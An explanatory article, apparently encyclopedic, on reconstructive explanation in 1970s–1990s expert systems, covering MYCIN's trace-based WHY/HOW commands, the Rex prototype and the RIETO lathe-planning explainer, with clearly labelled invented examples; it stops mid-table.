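# Expert-system explanations built separately from the system's own reasoning

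## What is a reconstructive explanation, and what was it meant to replace?

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a specialist field by applying stored knowledge, often as if-then rules supplied by human experts. Researchers built such programs from the 1970s onwards for medical diagnosis, financial planning and similar work, and from early on they wanted the programs to explain their answers. Usually, the program recorded the rules it had used and showed that record to whoever asked. In a reconstructive explanation, a second process, separate from the one that solved the problem, explains the answer to a reader, and may do so through steps the program never took. Michael Wick and William Thompson developed the approach between 1988 and 1992 and named it in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989).

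In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) criticized existing explanation facilities for suiting knowledge engineers far better than end users. Knowledge engineers build and maintain the system's knowledge, while end users act on its advice, like a doctor deciding whether to give the drug the program recommends. MYCIN, the best-known expert system, shows where this criticism came from.

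### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

A Stanford group developed MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend treatment. The program had the parts that became standard in expert systems. Its knowledge base held rules taken from physicians and tables of medical facts. One rule runs roughly like this: if the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain) and round, then there is strongly suggestive evidence, weighted 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The weight measures how far to believe the conclusion if the conditions certainly hold. A separate component, the inference engine, decided which rules to try and when. A working store held the facts about the current patient and the program's conclusions so far.

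The engine worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it gathered the rules that conclude something about identity and checked their conditions. If a condition was still unsettled, settling it became a new goal, which the engine pursued by applying more rules or asking the doctor. As it worked, it stored what Scott, Clancey and colleagues call the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node represents a goal and lists the rules the engine tried, whether each one succeeded, and the reason for any failure. This tree is MYCIN's trace, the record of the steps a program took to reach its answer.

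Explaining was easy once the program had a trace of its reasoning. MYCIN's rules used a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule as a readable sentence. To produce an explanation, it only had to find the right place in the tree.

The command WHY moved up the tree of goals. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints Rule 37. The organism is already known to be a Gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, so under this rule, if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. When the doctor types WHY again, the program gives the next goal up. It needs the organism's family to determine its identity,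 and Rule 3 connects the two. Typing WHY enough times would bring the doctor to the top goal of the consultation.

HOW moved down the tree. When the doctor asked how the program had established the point about oxygen, it cited Rule 27. When he asked how it had established the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question he had answered, because that branch ended with his answer.

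MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the Stanford group's book on MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP so that he could find errors. The group realised that the same display, translated into English, might be useful to physicians. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW.

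### Why the trace suits the builder

A trace is close to ideal for the knowledge engineer, who can use it to find the rule that produced a wrong diagnosis and repair it. It is harder for the end user to interpret. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, points out that a trace consists of rules already filled in with the details of one case, and that readers must know the rules well to work out which details mattered. The typical user, unlike the engineer, doesn't have that knowledge.

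Many rules and conditions also have little to do with the subject, so an accurate report of them tells a doctor about the program but very little about the disease. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, notes that most expert systems contain extra rules for internal bookkeeping, for efficiency, or for keeping the questioning sensible, and that all of these appear in the explanation. A MYCIN rule might check that a patient is over 17 before checking for alcoholism, only to avoid questions about a child's drinking. The order of the questions could also be arbitrary, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order.

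MYCIN's basic explanation facility gave the designer and the novice the same answer, a complaint Southwick makes about trace explanations generally. Gilbert adds that users who wanted a broad overview could get only a minutely detailed account, which repeated a deduction if the program had made it twice.

Editing could fix both of these faults by removing the bookkeeping and the repetitions from the trace. As early as 1980, a program called BLAH did something similar by keeping a list of what the user presumably already knew and cutting those items from the explanation. But editing cannot supply the reason behind each rule, which is missing from the trace because it was never in the program.

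William Clancey, a computer scientist, ran into this problem within three months of joining the MYCIN project. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 on why one short rule was so difficult to understand. The rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight (under seven in his 1993 recollection). He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. He faced the problem again when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and found that the explanation facility could do surprisingly little to help them.

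Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, supplies the reasoning that the rule leaves out. In a young child, the drug binds in the growing bones and the permanent teeth discolour. This is an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should not give the drug. MYCIN contained none of this reasoning. Because the intermediate steps are the same for every child, the program could go straight from the age to the prohibition and still give good advice, but it could only show the user that direct link. Typing WHY meant asking something like "which rule uses this piece of information, and what does that rule conclude?", so repeating the question would never produce the explanation about teeth.

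The missing justification is useful to doctors in practice. Clancey observes that experts sometimes break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about why the rule exists. A doctor who knows that tetracycline stains teeth can judge whether an infection is serious enough to accept the staining. Without that reason, the doctor can still follow or break the rule but has no basis for choosing between them.

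He also noticed that the expansion has no natural stopping point. His version has three intermediate steps, but he could have added how the drug binds, which molecules take part, and further chemical detail. Which steps to include depends on what the explanation is for and what the reader already knows. This can't be determined from a record of the program's run, so a person or another program has to choose.

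The first repairs added knowledge to the system. William Swartout's XPLAIN kept a record of the reasons behind its rules, and NEOMYCIN, Clancey's successor to MYCIN, spelled out its diagnostic strategy in separate rules about which goal to pursue next. When a user asked why it had posed a question about a recent hospital stay, NEOMYCIN could reply that it was looking into the patient's medical history to fill out the picture. That is a much better answer than a bare rule, though it still describes what the program was doing.

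### Letting the explanation take its own route

Wick and Thompson proposed tying a system's explanations less closely to its reasoning. The *line of reasoning* is the steps by which the system reached its answer, and the *line of explanation* is the steps by which the explanation leads its reader to that answer. (Paris, Wick and Thompson used this contrast as the title of a 1988 workshop paper.) *Coupling* is how closely the two lines are tied. A program makes a trace-based explanation by translating, pruning or adding to the trace, so the line of explanation follows the line of reasoning with some steps cut and some comments added. In a reconstructive explanation, a separate problem-solving process works out the line of explanation, which may differ from the line of reasoning.

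Tying explanations closely to the system's reasoning causes problems for the builder as well as the reader. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, describes knowledge engineers who had to consider how every design decision would look in an explanation, since an awkward method of reasoning would produce an awkward explanation. When explanation is separate from reasoning, the engineer can choose whatever method solves the problem best. Wick even suggests that if the system's strategy is too complicated for an end user to follow, the explainer could substitute a different, more understandable one.

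Reconstructive explanations vary in how much of the original reasoning they keep. Wick describes the explainer as reconstructing plausible connections between observed elements of the line of reasoning, so the account is still partly based on what the system did. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, adopted the approach for a manufacturing tool but did not use the trace at all. Their program looks for *possible* lines of reasoning that might justify whatever part of a plan the user has questioned.

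The words "plausible" and "justify" make it not obvious what such an account explains. Wick distinguishes decision explanations, which set out the steps taken to solve a problem, from world explanations, which concern objects and events, such as how the heart works. Southwick makes much the same distinction using the example of a dog that comes in soaking wet. Rain explains why the dog is wet, but explaining how someone inferred the rain is a separate task that requires describing that person's reasoning.

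A justification gives reasons for thinking an answer is right, whether or not those reasons produced it. The fact that tetracycline discolours teeth justifies MYCIN's tetracycline rule, but MYCIN never used that fact in its reasoning. Writers on the subject use "explain" and "justify" loosely. Clancey says he treats them as synonyms, though he mostly means making clear something that the reader has not understood.

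### Two answers about a fuel filter

Southwick imagines a car-maintenance program that has concluded that a clogged fuel filter made the engine die. The driver asks why the program reached that conclusion. A trace-based answer would be that the driver reported a spluttering engine and the program has a rule linking that symptom to a faulty filter. Southwick also gives a strategic answer, that the program checked the fuel system before the other two engine subsystems because the symptoms pointed there. A third, "deep" answer comes from a causal model and says that the clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

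A reconstructed answer might read as follows. The wording is an invented illustration, and no program produced it.

> An engine that splutters before it dies is probably running short of petrol, since an electrical fault would be more likely to stop it at once. Petrol passes through the filter on its way to the engine, and less gets through as dirt builds up. That fits what you saw, so the filter is the likely cause.

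The trace-based answer is accurate but not very useful to the driver. It doesn't explain why coughing should point to the filter when a failing fuel pump might also cause it. The illustration at least offers a mechanism that the driver can check against what he knows about cars, and a reason to set aside one rival diagnosis. It also goes further than the deep answer, which gives the cause behind a single rule and could be added to the trace as a note on that rule. The illustration starts from a different place and includes a comparison with electrical faults.

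Suppose the program contained only the rule about coughing engines. It did not compare fuel faults with electrical ones, and it had no information about how petrol flows. The paragraph could still be a perfectly good world explanation, and it might persuade a mechanic as a justification, but it would be mostly false as a decision explanation. It would have only its starting point, the spluttering, and its conclusion, the filter, in common with the program's reasoning. A driver who asks "why do you blame the filter?" could be asking for any of the three.

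### The fourth idea

By 1994 Wick was ready to place reconstruction in the history of the field. Summing up a workshop held the year before at the main international conference on artificial intelligence, Wick lists the core ideas behind research on expert-system explanation:

1. A trace of the program's execution can explain its problem solving. MYCIN is his example.
2. The knowledge in an expert system is a compiled form of deeper knowledge that justifies it. Here he cites XPLAIN, adding that what it offered seemed best suited to the knowledge engineer.
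3. Explanations can address different levels of problem solving, the strategy as well as the individual rule. This is Clancey's contribution.
4. Explanation is a complex problem-solving process in its own right, largely distinct from the process that solved the original problem. For this he cites his own work with Thompson.

He presents the first three as common ground, but writes only that recent research appeared to be heading towards the fourth, which was his own result. He names several other groups that had begun to treat explanation as problem solving. He also reports that participants at workshops in 1988 and 1990 had argued heatedly over whether explanation was a primary task for an expert system, on a level with solving the problem, and that in 1993 most participants agreed it was. That agreement is weaker than support for reconstruction, because someone can consider explanation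 a primary task and still want it to follow the trace. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, gave reconstructive explanation its own heading among the field's methods. They also found that real applications seldom used any of this research, and that most expert systems of their day gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

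## How did Wick and Thompson's system build an explanation?

Wick and Thompson built a prototype, Rex (short for Reconstructive Explainer), that worked on the output of an expert system. Rex took clues about how the system had reached its answer, discarded some, and searched a separate body of knowledge for an account leading from the facts of the case to that answer. It then turned the account into English.

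Paris, Wick and Thompson presented the idea in a four-page workshop paper in 1988. Wick and Thompson followed it with a six-page conference paper in 1989 and set it out in full in a 38-page article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1992. Their main claim, in the abstract of Wick and Thompson (1989), was that an effective explanation often needs to "substantially reorganize the line of reasoning" and add further information to support the result. They repeated that sentence almost word for word in the 1992 article.

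That sentence requires two changes to the trace. The explanation may put the steps in a different order, and it may contain facts the system never used. In earlier repairs such as BLAH and XPLAIN, the explanation still followed the program. An explainer free to depart from the program has to choose both the order and the content, and most of the possible choices are bad. It has a goal (an account its reader can follow) and many possible steps, but no fixed procedure for reaching that goal. Wick and Thompson called explanation a problem-solving process in this sense.

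Wick was also trying to improve the trace itself. In 1989 he and a colleague, Slagle, published Joe, a program that Southwick describes as an attempt to get as much information as possible out of a reasoning trace. Joe used the journalist's questions: who, what, where, when, why and how. To answer "who", it recorded who made each data entry, and to answer "when", it recorded the time of each value. It could also use these times to work out how events were related in time, without anyone having to write those relations down. It answered "what", "how" and "why" from the trace in the usual way. Wick and Slagle wanted users to get the essentials quickly, as readers do from the opening paragraph of a good news story.

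Lacave and Diez list the Joe paper next to the 1992 article under reconstructive explanation, but Southwick's description fits the program better. In his account, Joe's answers all came from the trace or from records Joe kept beside it, and he mentions no second process that searched for a different route to the answer.

### Clues, filter, explainer, text

According to Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Rex leaves the expert system unchanged and starts work after the system has finished reasoning. This was practical for teams that already had a working expert system, because Rex needed only some information about the run. XPLAIN could explain a program because it had written that program, so these teams would have had to start again to use it.

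Lacave and Diez describe step by step how Rex used that information. They don't discuss how each step might fail, but the weak points are not hard to find.

The expert system solves a case in its usual way and outputs a set of clues about its reasoning. For a diagnostic program, the clues might be the symptoms it used, the hypotheses it considered and the one it chose. Rex gets no other information about the run, so it can't check whether a clue is correct. If the program decides by adding up scores, the clues may record which hypothesis won but not why.

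A filter receives the clues and selects which parts of the reasoning to pass on, taking the problem's restrictions into account. The danger is that it may drop the step on which the answer depended, because the next stage cannot detect the gap. It can also pass on a step that means nothing outside the program, such as a rule that exists only to save computing time.

The explainer receives the clues that got through, together with a second store of knowledge about the same subject, which Lacave and Diez call the explanation domain. The systematic review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) compares this store to a textbook, describing Rex as mapping the expert system's run onto a textbook representation of the field. A textbook on infections covers which organisms cause which symptoms and why a drug works, but not the order in which MYCIN tried its rules.

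Barzilay and colleagues describe this knowledge as mainly causal and completely separate from the expert system's own. Rex searches it for a chain of states of affairs, joined by causal links, that leads from the data of the case to the conclusion the expert system has already reached. The clues serve as intermediate points in the chain. Rex then outputs the set of concepts along the chain it has found.

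The search may find nothing because nobody recorded one of the links. It may find several routes, in which case Rex has to choose one with no way to determine which matches what happened to the patient or engine. Worse, it may find a plausible route to a wrong diagnosis, since in most fields a symptom has several possible causes and a good causal store will connect it to all of them. The existence of a route is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

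A final module translates the chosen concepts into natural language. Lacave and Diez classify the results as macro-level explanations, which cover the main path from the evidence to the conclusion, whereas MYCIN's answers covered one rule at a time. They also complain that explanation programs in general tended to produce disjointed text. The word "because" creates a less visible problem, since it can introduce either the grounds for an inference or a cause. If a module mixes the two, readers won't know whether they are learning about the program or about its subject.

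### A damp wall

The following case is an invented illustration, with made-up rules, scores and wording. Rex never ran it.

A homeowner consults an expert system about a damp patch on a ground-floor wall. He reports that the stain stops 70 centimetres above the floor, doesn't grow after rain, and has a white crust along its upper edge. He also reports that a flowerbed lies against the outside of the wall, and that its soil reaches higher than the damp-proof course, a waterproof layer near the base of the wall that stops moisture rising.

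The program keeps a score for each of three hypotheses: soil has bridged the damp-proof course, the damp-proof course has failed, or a gutter is leaking. It applies four rules.

- Rule 2: if the room is on the ground floor, skip the questions about the roof.
- Rule 14: if the stain stops below one metre, add 4 points to "bridged" and 4 to "failed".
- Rule 19: if the stain does not grow after rain, take 3 points from "leaking gutter".
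- Rule 23: if soil outside is higher than the damp-proof course, add 5 points to "bridged".

No rule mentions the crust. The final scores are 9 for "bridged", 4 for "failed" and minus 3 for "leaking gutter", so the program concludes that soil has bridged the damp-proof course.

The clues consist of the homeowner's four reports, the four rules, the three scores and the conclusion. If the filter is set for homeowners, it drops the rules, the scores and the two losing hypotheses. It also drops the report about rain, because that report only counted against the gutter. The explainer receives the height of the stain, the crust, the flowerbed and the conclusion.

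The explainer's textbook knowledge has links for all of these. Soil touching brick above the damp-proof course lets water bypass that barrier. Water in brick climbs until evaporation stops it, leaving a stain with a definite top edge. Evaporating groundwater leaves salts on the surface. The explainer can therefore connect the flowerbed to the stain and the crust in a single chain, which the text module writes out.

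> The soil in your flowerbed has bridged your damp-proof course by touching the wall above it. That layer stops water coming up from below, but not water that enters higher up. The water climbs through the brick until it evaporates, which is why the stain stops at 70 centimetres. It leaves behind salts from the soil, which form the white crust.

| Part of the explanation | Where it came from |
|---|---|
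| The soil is higher than the damp-proof course | The trace (Rule 23 used it) |
| The layer stops water from below but not water that enters above it | The explainer |
| The stain stops at 70 centimetres | The trace (Rule 14 used it) |
| Evaporation determines where the stain stops | The explainer |
| There is a white crust | The homeowner's report; no rule used it |
| The crust consists of salts from the soil | The explainer |
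| Soil has bridged the damp-proof course | The trace (the program's conclusion) |

For a homeowner, this is a much better answer than four rule numbers and a score, because he can go outside, look at the flowerbed, and know how to fix the problem with a spade. The explanation also starts with the flowerbed, because the water starts there, although the program started with the room and the stain and reached the flowerbed last.

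The crust on the wall is real, and the text presents it as part of what the diagnosis accounts for, but the program would have reached the same answer without it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a reconstructive explanation as a story about the input features that contributed to a prediction. The crust is part of the system's story but did not contribute to the diagnosis, so the description holds only if the clues and the filter keep unused facts out.

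The explanation also omits the runner-up hypothesis, a failed damp-proof course. That would account for the low stain and the salts just as well, but it needs a different and probably more expensive repair. Only the flowerbed separated the two hypotheses. The homeowner reads a coherent account and never learns that most of the evidence also fits the other diagnosis. If the filter had let the losing hypotheses through, the explainer could have mentioned this.

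### What the filter controls

The filter therefore determines how closely the explanation is coupled to the system's own reasoning, although Lacave and Diez do not put it that way. The line of explanation has to account for every clue that passes the filter, so the more clues pass, the less freedom the explainer has in choosing a route.

If the filter lets everything through, the explainer must include the four rules, the points and the losing hypotheses, so the explanation follows the program's steps closely. A knowledge engineer would want this kind of explanation because it makes errors possible to find, such as Rule 14 giving "failed" 4 points when it should have given 6.

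But this setting also requires the explainer to account for rules it cannot explain well. Rule 2, for example, exists only to avoid pointless questions, and no textbook on damp covers it. The explainer would have to leave the rule unexplained or copy it straight from the trace, which an engineer could read directly. Kühn and Birk likewise hold that only a trace-based explanation can show an engineer whether the system works correctly.

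At the other extreme, the filter passes only the facts of the case and the conclusion. The explainer can then justify the answer in any way its knowledge allows. Kühn and Birk think this can be the right choice for end users, who mostly want to know why a proposed solution is adequate. But it gives the engineer nothing to use for debugging. Two programs with entirely different rules would receive the same explanation if they gave the same answer to the same case, even if one of them reached it because of a typing error.

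Rex's appeal lay in the settings between these extremes, where the explanation keeps some of the run and replaces the rest with something more readable. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) suggest in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* that lay users might prefer an explanation that is less accurate but easier to understand, while experts might want a technical and precise one. A system that separates explanation from reasoning can serve both. But they also write that explanations in such systems are typically meant to reconstruct the system's behaviour precisely. These aims conflict, because every clue the filter removes to improve readability makes the reconstruction less precise.

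Somebody also has to choose the setting beforehand. Lacave and Diez place Rex among the non-adaptive methods, which cannot update their information about the user while they run and generally use a fixed level of detail. If the homeowner in the illustration turned out to be a surveyor who wanted to know about the rejected diagnoses, Rex would not adjust its explanation for him.

### What Rex cost, and whether it worked

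In both abstracts, Wick and Thompson write that they *argue* for "significant improvements" over traditional explanations, but they don't mention a test with readers. In 1994 Wick used a stronger word, writing that the two of them had "demonstrated" that reconstruction could produce improved explanations, though he gave no figures and described no experiment. The accounts of Rex by Lacave and Diez and by Barzilay and colleagues don't report an evaluation either. Rex is therefore evidence that a program could build explanations this way, but these sources contain no data on whether end users understood more or made better decisions.

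In 1998, Barzilay and colleagues called it an obvious problem that Rex has to carry out additional reasoning very similar to the expert system's own. In the damp wall example, a store of knowledge that can connect flowerbeds, groundwater, stains and salts is already a good part of a program for diagnosing damp. Somebody has to write that knowledge and keep it consistent with the expert system's rules. If a specialist corrects Rule 14 and nobody updates the store, Rex will keep explaining the new answers with the old theory.

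Barzilay and colleagues wanted a domain expert to build the reasoning and a communication engineer to build the explanations, without the engineer having to replicate the expert's work. They proposed that the expert system itself fill in a second description of the case, written for communication, while it reasons. This removes the duplicate search. It also makes the explanation depend on the system's run again, because the explanation can use only what the system recorded during that run.

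### Sending the explanation back to the problem solver

By then, Wick had found a use for the duplicated reasoning. He described this use in his 1994 summary of the 1993 workshop on explanation.

The workshop began from a grid with three dimensions. The first was the type of problem, such as diagnosis or design. The second was the kind of model the program has of the thing it reasons about, which might describe what the parts do or how they fit together. The third was the method that directs the problem solving, such as proposing candidate solutions and testing each one. Builders had found, often in retrospect, that a system's ability to explain itself depended on the combination of the three. The participants concluded that the grid had left out the user and the context, which both interact with everything in it. They also concluded that models of six things are enough to support explanation: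 the artifact, the solution, the process, the domain, the control of the reasoning, and the user. These models had to allow several viewpoints so that a system could tailor its explanations to different people.

The participants thought that with trace-based techniques, knowing the system's method is mainly useful for comparative questions such as "what if?" and "why not?". They thought reconstruction could remove the need to consult the method even for these, at least for some users. If the homeowner asks why the program doesn't blame the gutter, the trace-based answer is that Rule 19 took away three points, while a reconstructed answer could be that a leaking gutter wets a wall from above and gets worse when it rains. Wick adds that reconstruction raises "a number of difficult issues" but does not list them in the summary.

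Wick then describes three ways of connecting explanation to problem solving. In the traditional one, which Rex follows, the system solves the problem and an explainer afterwards communicates the solution.

In a closer arrangement, the system uses explanations while it is still reasoning, though they don't change its overall strategy. It might use a reconstructive explainer to work out how certain hypotheses *could* have come about. If several different problem-solving methods support one hypothesis, the system can raise its confidence in it. This is like getting a second opinion, but if one specialist wrote both the rules and the textbook knowledge, agreement between them may only show that he was consistent.

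Wick was most excited by the third arrangement, in which an explanation can change the system's strategy. The change may start with the user, who mentions something that leads the system to switch to a better approach, or with the system's own explainer. Wick compares the second case to describing a problem at work to someone and noticing, halfway through, something you had missed. A trace-based explanation has trouble producing this effect because it starts from what the system has already used. A reconstructed explanation can include information or hypotheses that the original reasoning never used, and the system can act on them.

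He thought this might be especially useful when nobody is certain that the system's strategy is sound, as with a system that has learned rules from experience. Trying to justify such a rule "may very well point to exceptions" that the learning process had missed.

Suppose nobody wrote Rule 23 in the damp wall example, and the program learned it from 200 past surveys in which high soil almost always went with a bridged damp-proof course. The explainer tries to justify the rule and finds that high soil causes damp by touching the brick. Its textbook knowledge also covers the waterproof coatings that builders sometimes apply to the outside of a wall to keep the soil's moisture off the brick. None of the 200 houses had a coating, so the program could not have learned this exception from the surveys. It can now add a question about coatings before it applies the rule.

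The check works only because the explainer has information that the rules lack, so in this role the second body of knowledge is no longer a wasteful copy. Kühn and Birk similarly claim that separating their manufacturing tool from the problem solver allows what they call an independent verification of the solution. For Wick, then, explanation could be a separate process and still be connected to the reasoning. Barzilay and colleagues report that he argued in 1993, on philosophical grounds, against a clean division between the two.

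In the 1994 article, Wick proposes such a system but does not report having built one. It would need a different kind of search from the one that produced the homeowner's explanation. To satisfy the homeowner, the explainer can stop once it has a complete chain from the flowerbed to the stain, but it would then miss the waterproof coating. To find exceptions, it has to keep looking for facts that would break the chain.

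## How can a program explain an answer without seeing how it was reached?

RIETO (Reconstructive Integrated Explanation Tool) needs no clues from the expert system's run, whereas Rex always needed some, even if its filter then discarded most of them. Kühn and Birk built RIETO at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence to explain production plans for lathes. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and the plan lists the cuts that turn a plain cylinder into, for example, a drive shaft. For each cut, the plan gives the tool, the cutting speed (how fast the metal moves past the tool), the feed (how far the tool advances with each turn) and the depth. The drive shaft in Kühn and Birk's example takes seven cuts, one at 450 metres per minute with a feed of 0.45 millimetres per revolution.

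A machinist who doubts the 450 can ask RIETO about it. RIETO then searches its knowledge for a rule that the figure satisfies. The search does not depend on how the planner, which may be a person, arrived at the figure.

Kühn and Birk objected to Wick and Thompson's own definition of explanation as a process that takes an information-processing system's operation as input and produces a description of it. Kühn and Birk thought this definition described trace-based explanation well but was misleading about reconstructive explanation. It doesn't fit RIETO, which never receives the system's operation as input.

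### Four inputs and no trace

RIETO's first input is the problem description, a set of particular facts such as the length of the blank, the material and the machine. The second is the solution, also a set of facts, such as the speed of the first cut. The third is the knowledge base, and the fourth is a question about one item in the solution, which Kühn and Birk call the explanation target.

The quality of the answers depends mostly on the knowledge base. To fill it, the group picked a typical finished plan from a filing cabinet and asked an expert to explain it, using textbook passages and his own experience. They stored the passages and his comments as ordinary text, then turned some of it step by step into formal rules. Each rule kept a link to the text behind it and to its source, and some also linked to a reason. A rule could be strict or a recommendation that a plan should follow whenever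 possible.

This procedure collects reasons while someone is there to give them. MYCIN's builders, by contrast, left out the reason behind the tetracycline rule, and no later work on the trace could recover it. Kühn and Birk claim that the procedure guarantees all the relevant knowledge, both for making plans and for explaining them. That seems too strong, because an expert who explains typical plans may never mention what he would do with an unusual one.

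The planner and the explainer share this knowledge base, so RIETO, unlike Rex, doesn't require anyone to maintain a second one. The disadvantage is that RIETO can detect when a plan breaks a rule, but it can't detect an error in the rule itself, because the planner and the explainer both use that rule.

### The form of an answer

Suppose the user asks about E, a particular fact in the plan. An explanation X consists of a set T of general rules and a set A of particular facts, and it has to meet three conditions:

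- X = T ∪ A entails E, so that E must be true if everything in X is true.
- X is minimal, which means that the deduction needs every statement in it.
- X does not contain E. Otherwise "the speed is 500 because the speed is 500" would pass.

RIETO keeps T to a single rule, and A contains one fact for each of the rule's conditions. In a session that Kühn and Birk reproduce, the user asks why the insert (the replaceable cutting tip) in the second cut has size 15. RIETO shows rule rcm11, which recommends a square insert of size 15 for cuts with a medium chip section. The size follows from that rule and the fact that this cut has a medium chip section.

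Kühn and Birk took the form from the philosopher Carl Hempel. He held that a scientific explanation is a valid deduction from true premises, including a law of nature without which the deduction would fail. Such a deduction shows that, given the laws and the circumstances, we should have expected the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives two well-known counterexamples. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high. Similarly, it is presumably a law that men who regularly take birth control pills do not become pregnant. One can deduce from it that John Jones, who regularly takes them, will not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why he won't.

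So a deduction can be valid and minimal and still leave out what produced the outcome. This is a serious objection to a theory of scientific explanation, but it is less serious for RIETO, which searches for reasons to accept a value rather than reporting where the value came from. The explanation of the insert would be just as valid if the planner had chosen size 15 because it was the only size left in the drawer.

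Numbers cause a different problem, which Kühn and Birk do not address. Many of their rules set limits, and a rule that the speed should stay below 800 does not entail a speed of 500, because 300 would also satisfy it. The entailment holds only in the other direction, since a speed of 500 must be below 800. They nevertheless treat such a rule as a logically correct explanation of the planned value whenever the value is within the limit. In these cases RIETO shows only that the plan is allowed to use 500, which gives no reason to prefer it to any other permitted speed.

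Researchers still use nearly the same form of explanation for logic puzzles, where the premises do entail the conclusion. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025), an explanation step derives a new fact from some of the known facts and some of the puzzle's constraints. To find a minimal step, a program assumes the new fact is false and looks for a set of statements that contradict each other but would stop doing so if any one were removed. In a sudoku, for example, it might assume that a cell does not contain a 7 and find this impossible because the other eight digits are already in the row. The steps can also form a sequence, with later steps using facts from earlier ones, whereas RIETO answers with one rule at a time.

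The program that solves such a problem may already have a proof of its answer, but that proof has much the same fault as MYCIN's trace. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) points out that solver-generated proofs do not directly give users a step-wise explanation, in which each step derives one simple fact from a few constraints the user wrote and from facts already established.

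### Choosing a rule for one cut

RIETO uses four criteria to decide which rule to show. The example below is invented, though its rules R1 and R2 resemble ones that Kühn and Birk give.

A plan for a large lot of cast-iron parts includes a rough cut (one that removes a lot of metal quickly) with a speed of 500 metres per minute and a feed of 0.6 millimetres per revolution. The user asks why the speed is 500. The knowledge base contains these rules:

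| Rule | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Rough cut, cast iron | Speed below 800 and feed below 0.8 |
| R2 | Cast iron | Speed below 600 |
| R3 | Alloyed steel | Speed below 400 |
| R4 | Large lot | Speed of at least 700 |
| rcm11 | Medium chip section | Square insert of size 15 |

RIETO's question pertinence test keeps every rule whose conclusion mentions the attribute in the question. This removes rcm11, which concerns the insert. The test ignores the planned value, so R4 stays in although it contradicts a speed of 500. Kühn and Birk wanted the test to keep contrary rules because the program needs them for other answers.

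**Problem adequacy.** The rule has to apply to the case, so RIETO tries to prove the rule's conditions from the problem description. This removes R3, because the part is not made of alloyed steel. If the description gives the material only as GGG80, for example, RIETO has to derive that this is a kind of cast iron. The facts it proves this way become the set A in the explanation.

**Solution consistency** requires the plan to satisfy the rule's whole conclusion, including any parts that the user didn't ask about. RIETO drops R4 here because the plan's speed of 500 is less than 700. If the plan's feed were 0.9, RIETO would drop R1 as well, even though the speed is within R1's limit. Kühn and Birk considered checking only the speed, but decided that this would mislead users, who would think R1 supported the plan when the plan violated half of its conclusion.

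They acknowledge that this criterion introduces a bias in favour of the given solution. In the illustration, the lot size is a reason to cut faster, perhaps because seconds saved on each part add up, so the answer to "why 500?" will not include the lot size.

**Specificity.** R1 and R2 are left, and RIETO should now show the one that fits the case more closely. A case includes both a problem and its solution, so Kühn and Birk distinguish two kinds of fit. A rule is more specific to the problem when its conditions are closer to the problem description, which RIETO determines from hierarchies of objects in the knowledge base. R1 is more specific to the problem because it covers rough cuts in cast iron, while R2 covers any cut in cast iron. A rule is more specific to the solution when its conclusion is closer to the planned value. For numbers, RIETO compares intervals and treats one as more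 specific if it lies inside the other, or if the two overlap and it is shorter. R2 is more specific to the solution because its interval, speeds below 600, lies inside R1's, speeds below 800.

Kühn and Birk do not say which measure takes priority. If RIETO can't separate several rules by specificity, it presents the first one it found, with a note that there are more arguments for the plan, which the user can ask to see. That is a sensible way to handle a tie, but the choice matters here because a machinist who sees only R1 may think he can safely raise the speed to 750, when R2 sets the limit at 600.

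Ranking rules by their specificity to the problem can also favor a rule with an irrelevant condition, much as Hempel's model accepts the birth control pills as part of an explanation. Suppose another rule had the same limits as R1 but applied only to rough cuts on cast-iron drive shafts. For a drive shaft, the criterion would rank it above R1, even if the shape of the part did not affect the speed. An expert who explains his own rules may be unlikely to add such a condition, but the criterion would not detect one.

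The program doesn't have to run these tests in the order given. RIETO checks question pertinence first because the test takes little computation and leaves far fewer rules to examine. Proving the conditions takes a lot of computation, so Kühn and Birk suggest that it might be better to check consistency and specificity before problem adequacy. The program would then have to keep the rules that ranked second and third, since the most specific one might not apply.

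### "Why not 750?"

A user with some experience often expects a particular value and wants to know what is wrong with it. RIETO lets the user enter that value as an alternative and ask about its drawbacks.

The first two criteria don't depend on the value, so RIETO can use them as before. The rules that pass both form a set that Kühn and Birk call KQP, which here contains R1, R2 and R4. RIETO then applies solution consistency twice. The rules consistent with the original 500 form KQPS, which contains R1 and R2. Those consistent with the alternative 750 form KQPA, which contains R1 and R4.

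Comparing the two sets sorts the arguments into three groups. In the table, KQPS \ KQPA means the rules in KQPS but not in KQPA, and KQPS ∩ KQPA means the rules in both.

| Set | Rule | What it means for the user |
|---|---|---|
| KQPS \ KQPA | R2 | Supports 500 and opposes 750, because cast iron needs a speed below 600 |
| KQPA \ KQPS | R4 | Supports 750 and opposes 500, because a large lot needs a speed of at least 700 |
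| KQPS ∩ KQPA | R1 | Allows both speeds |

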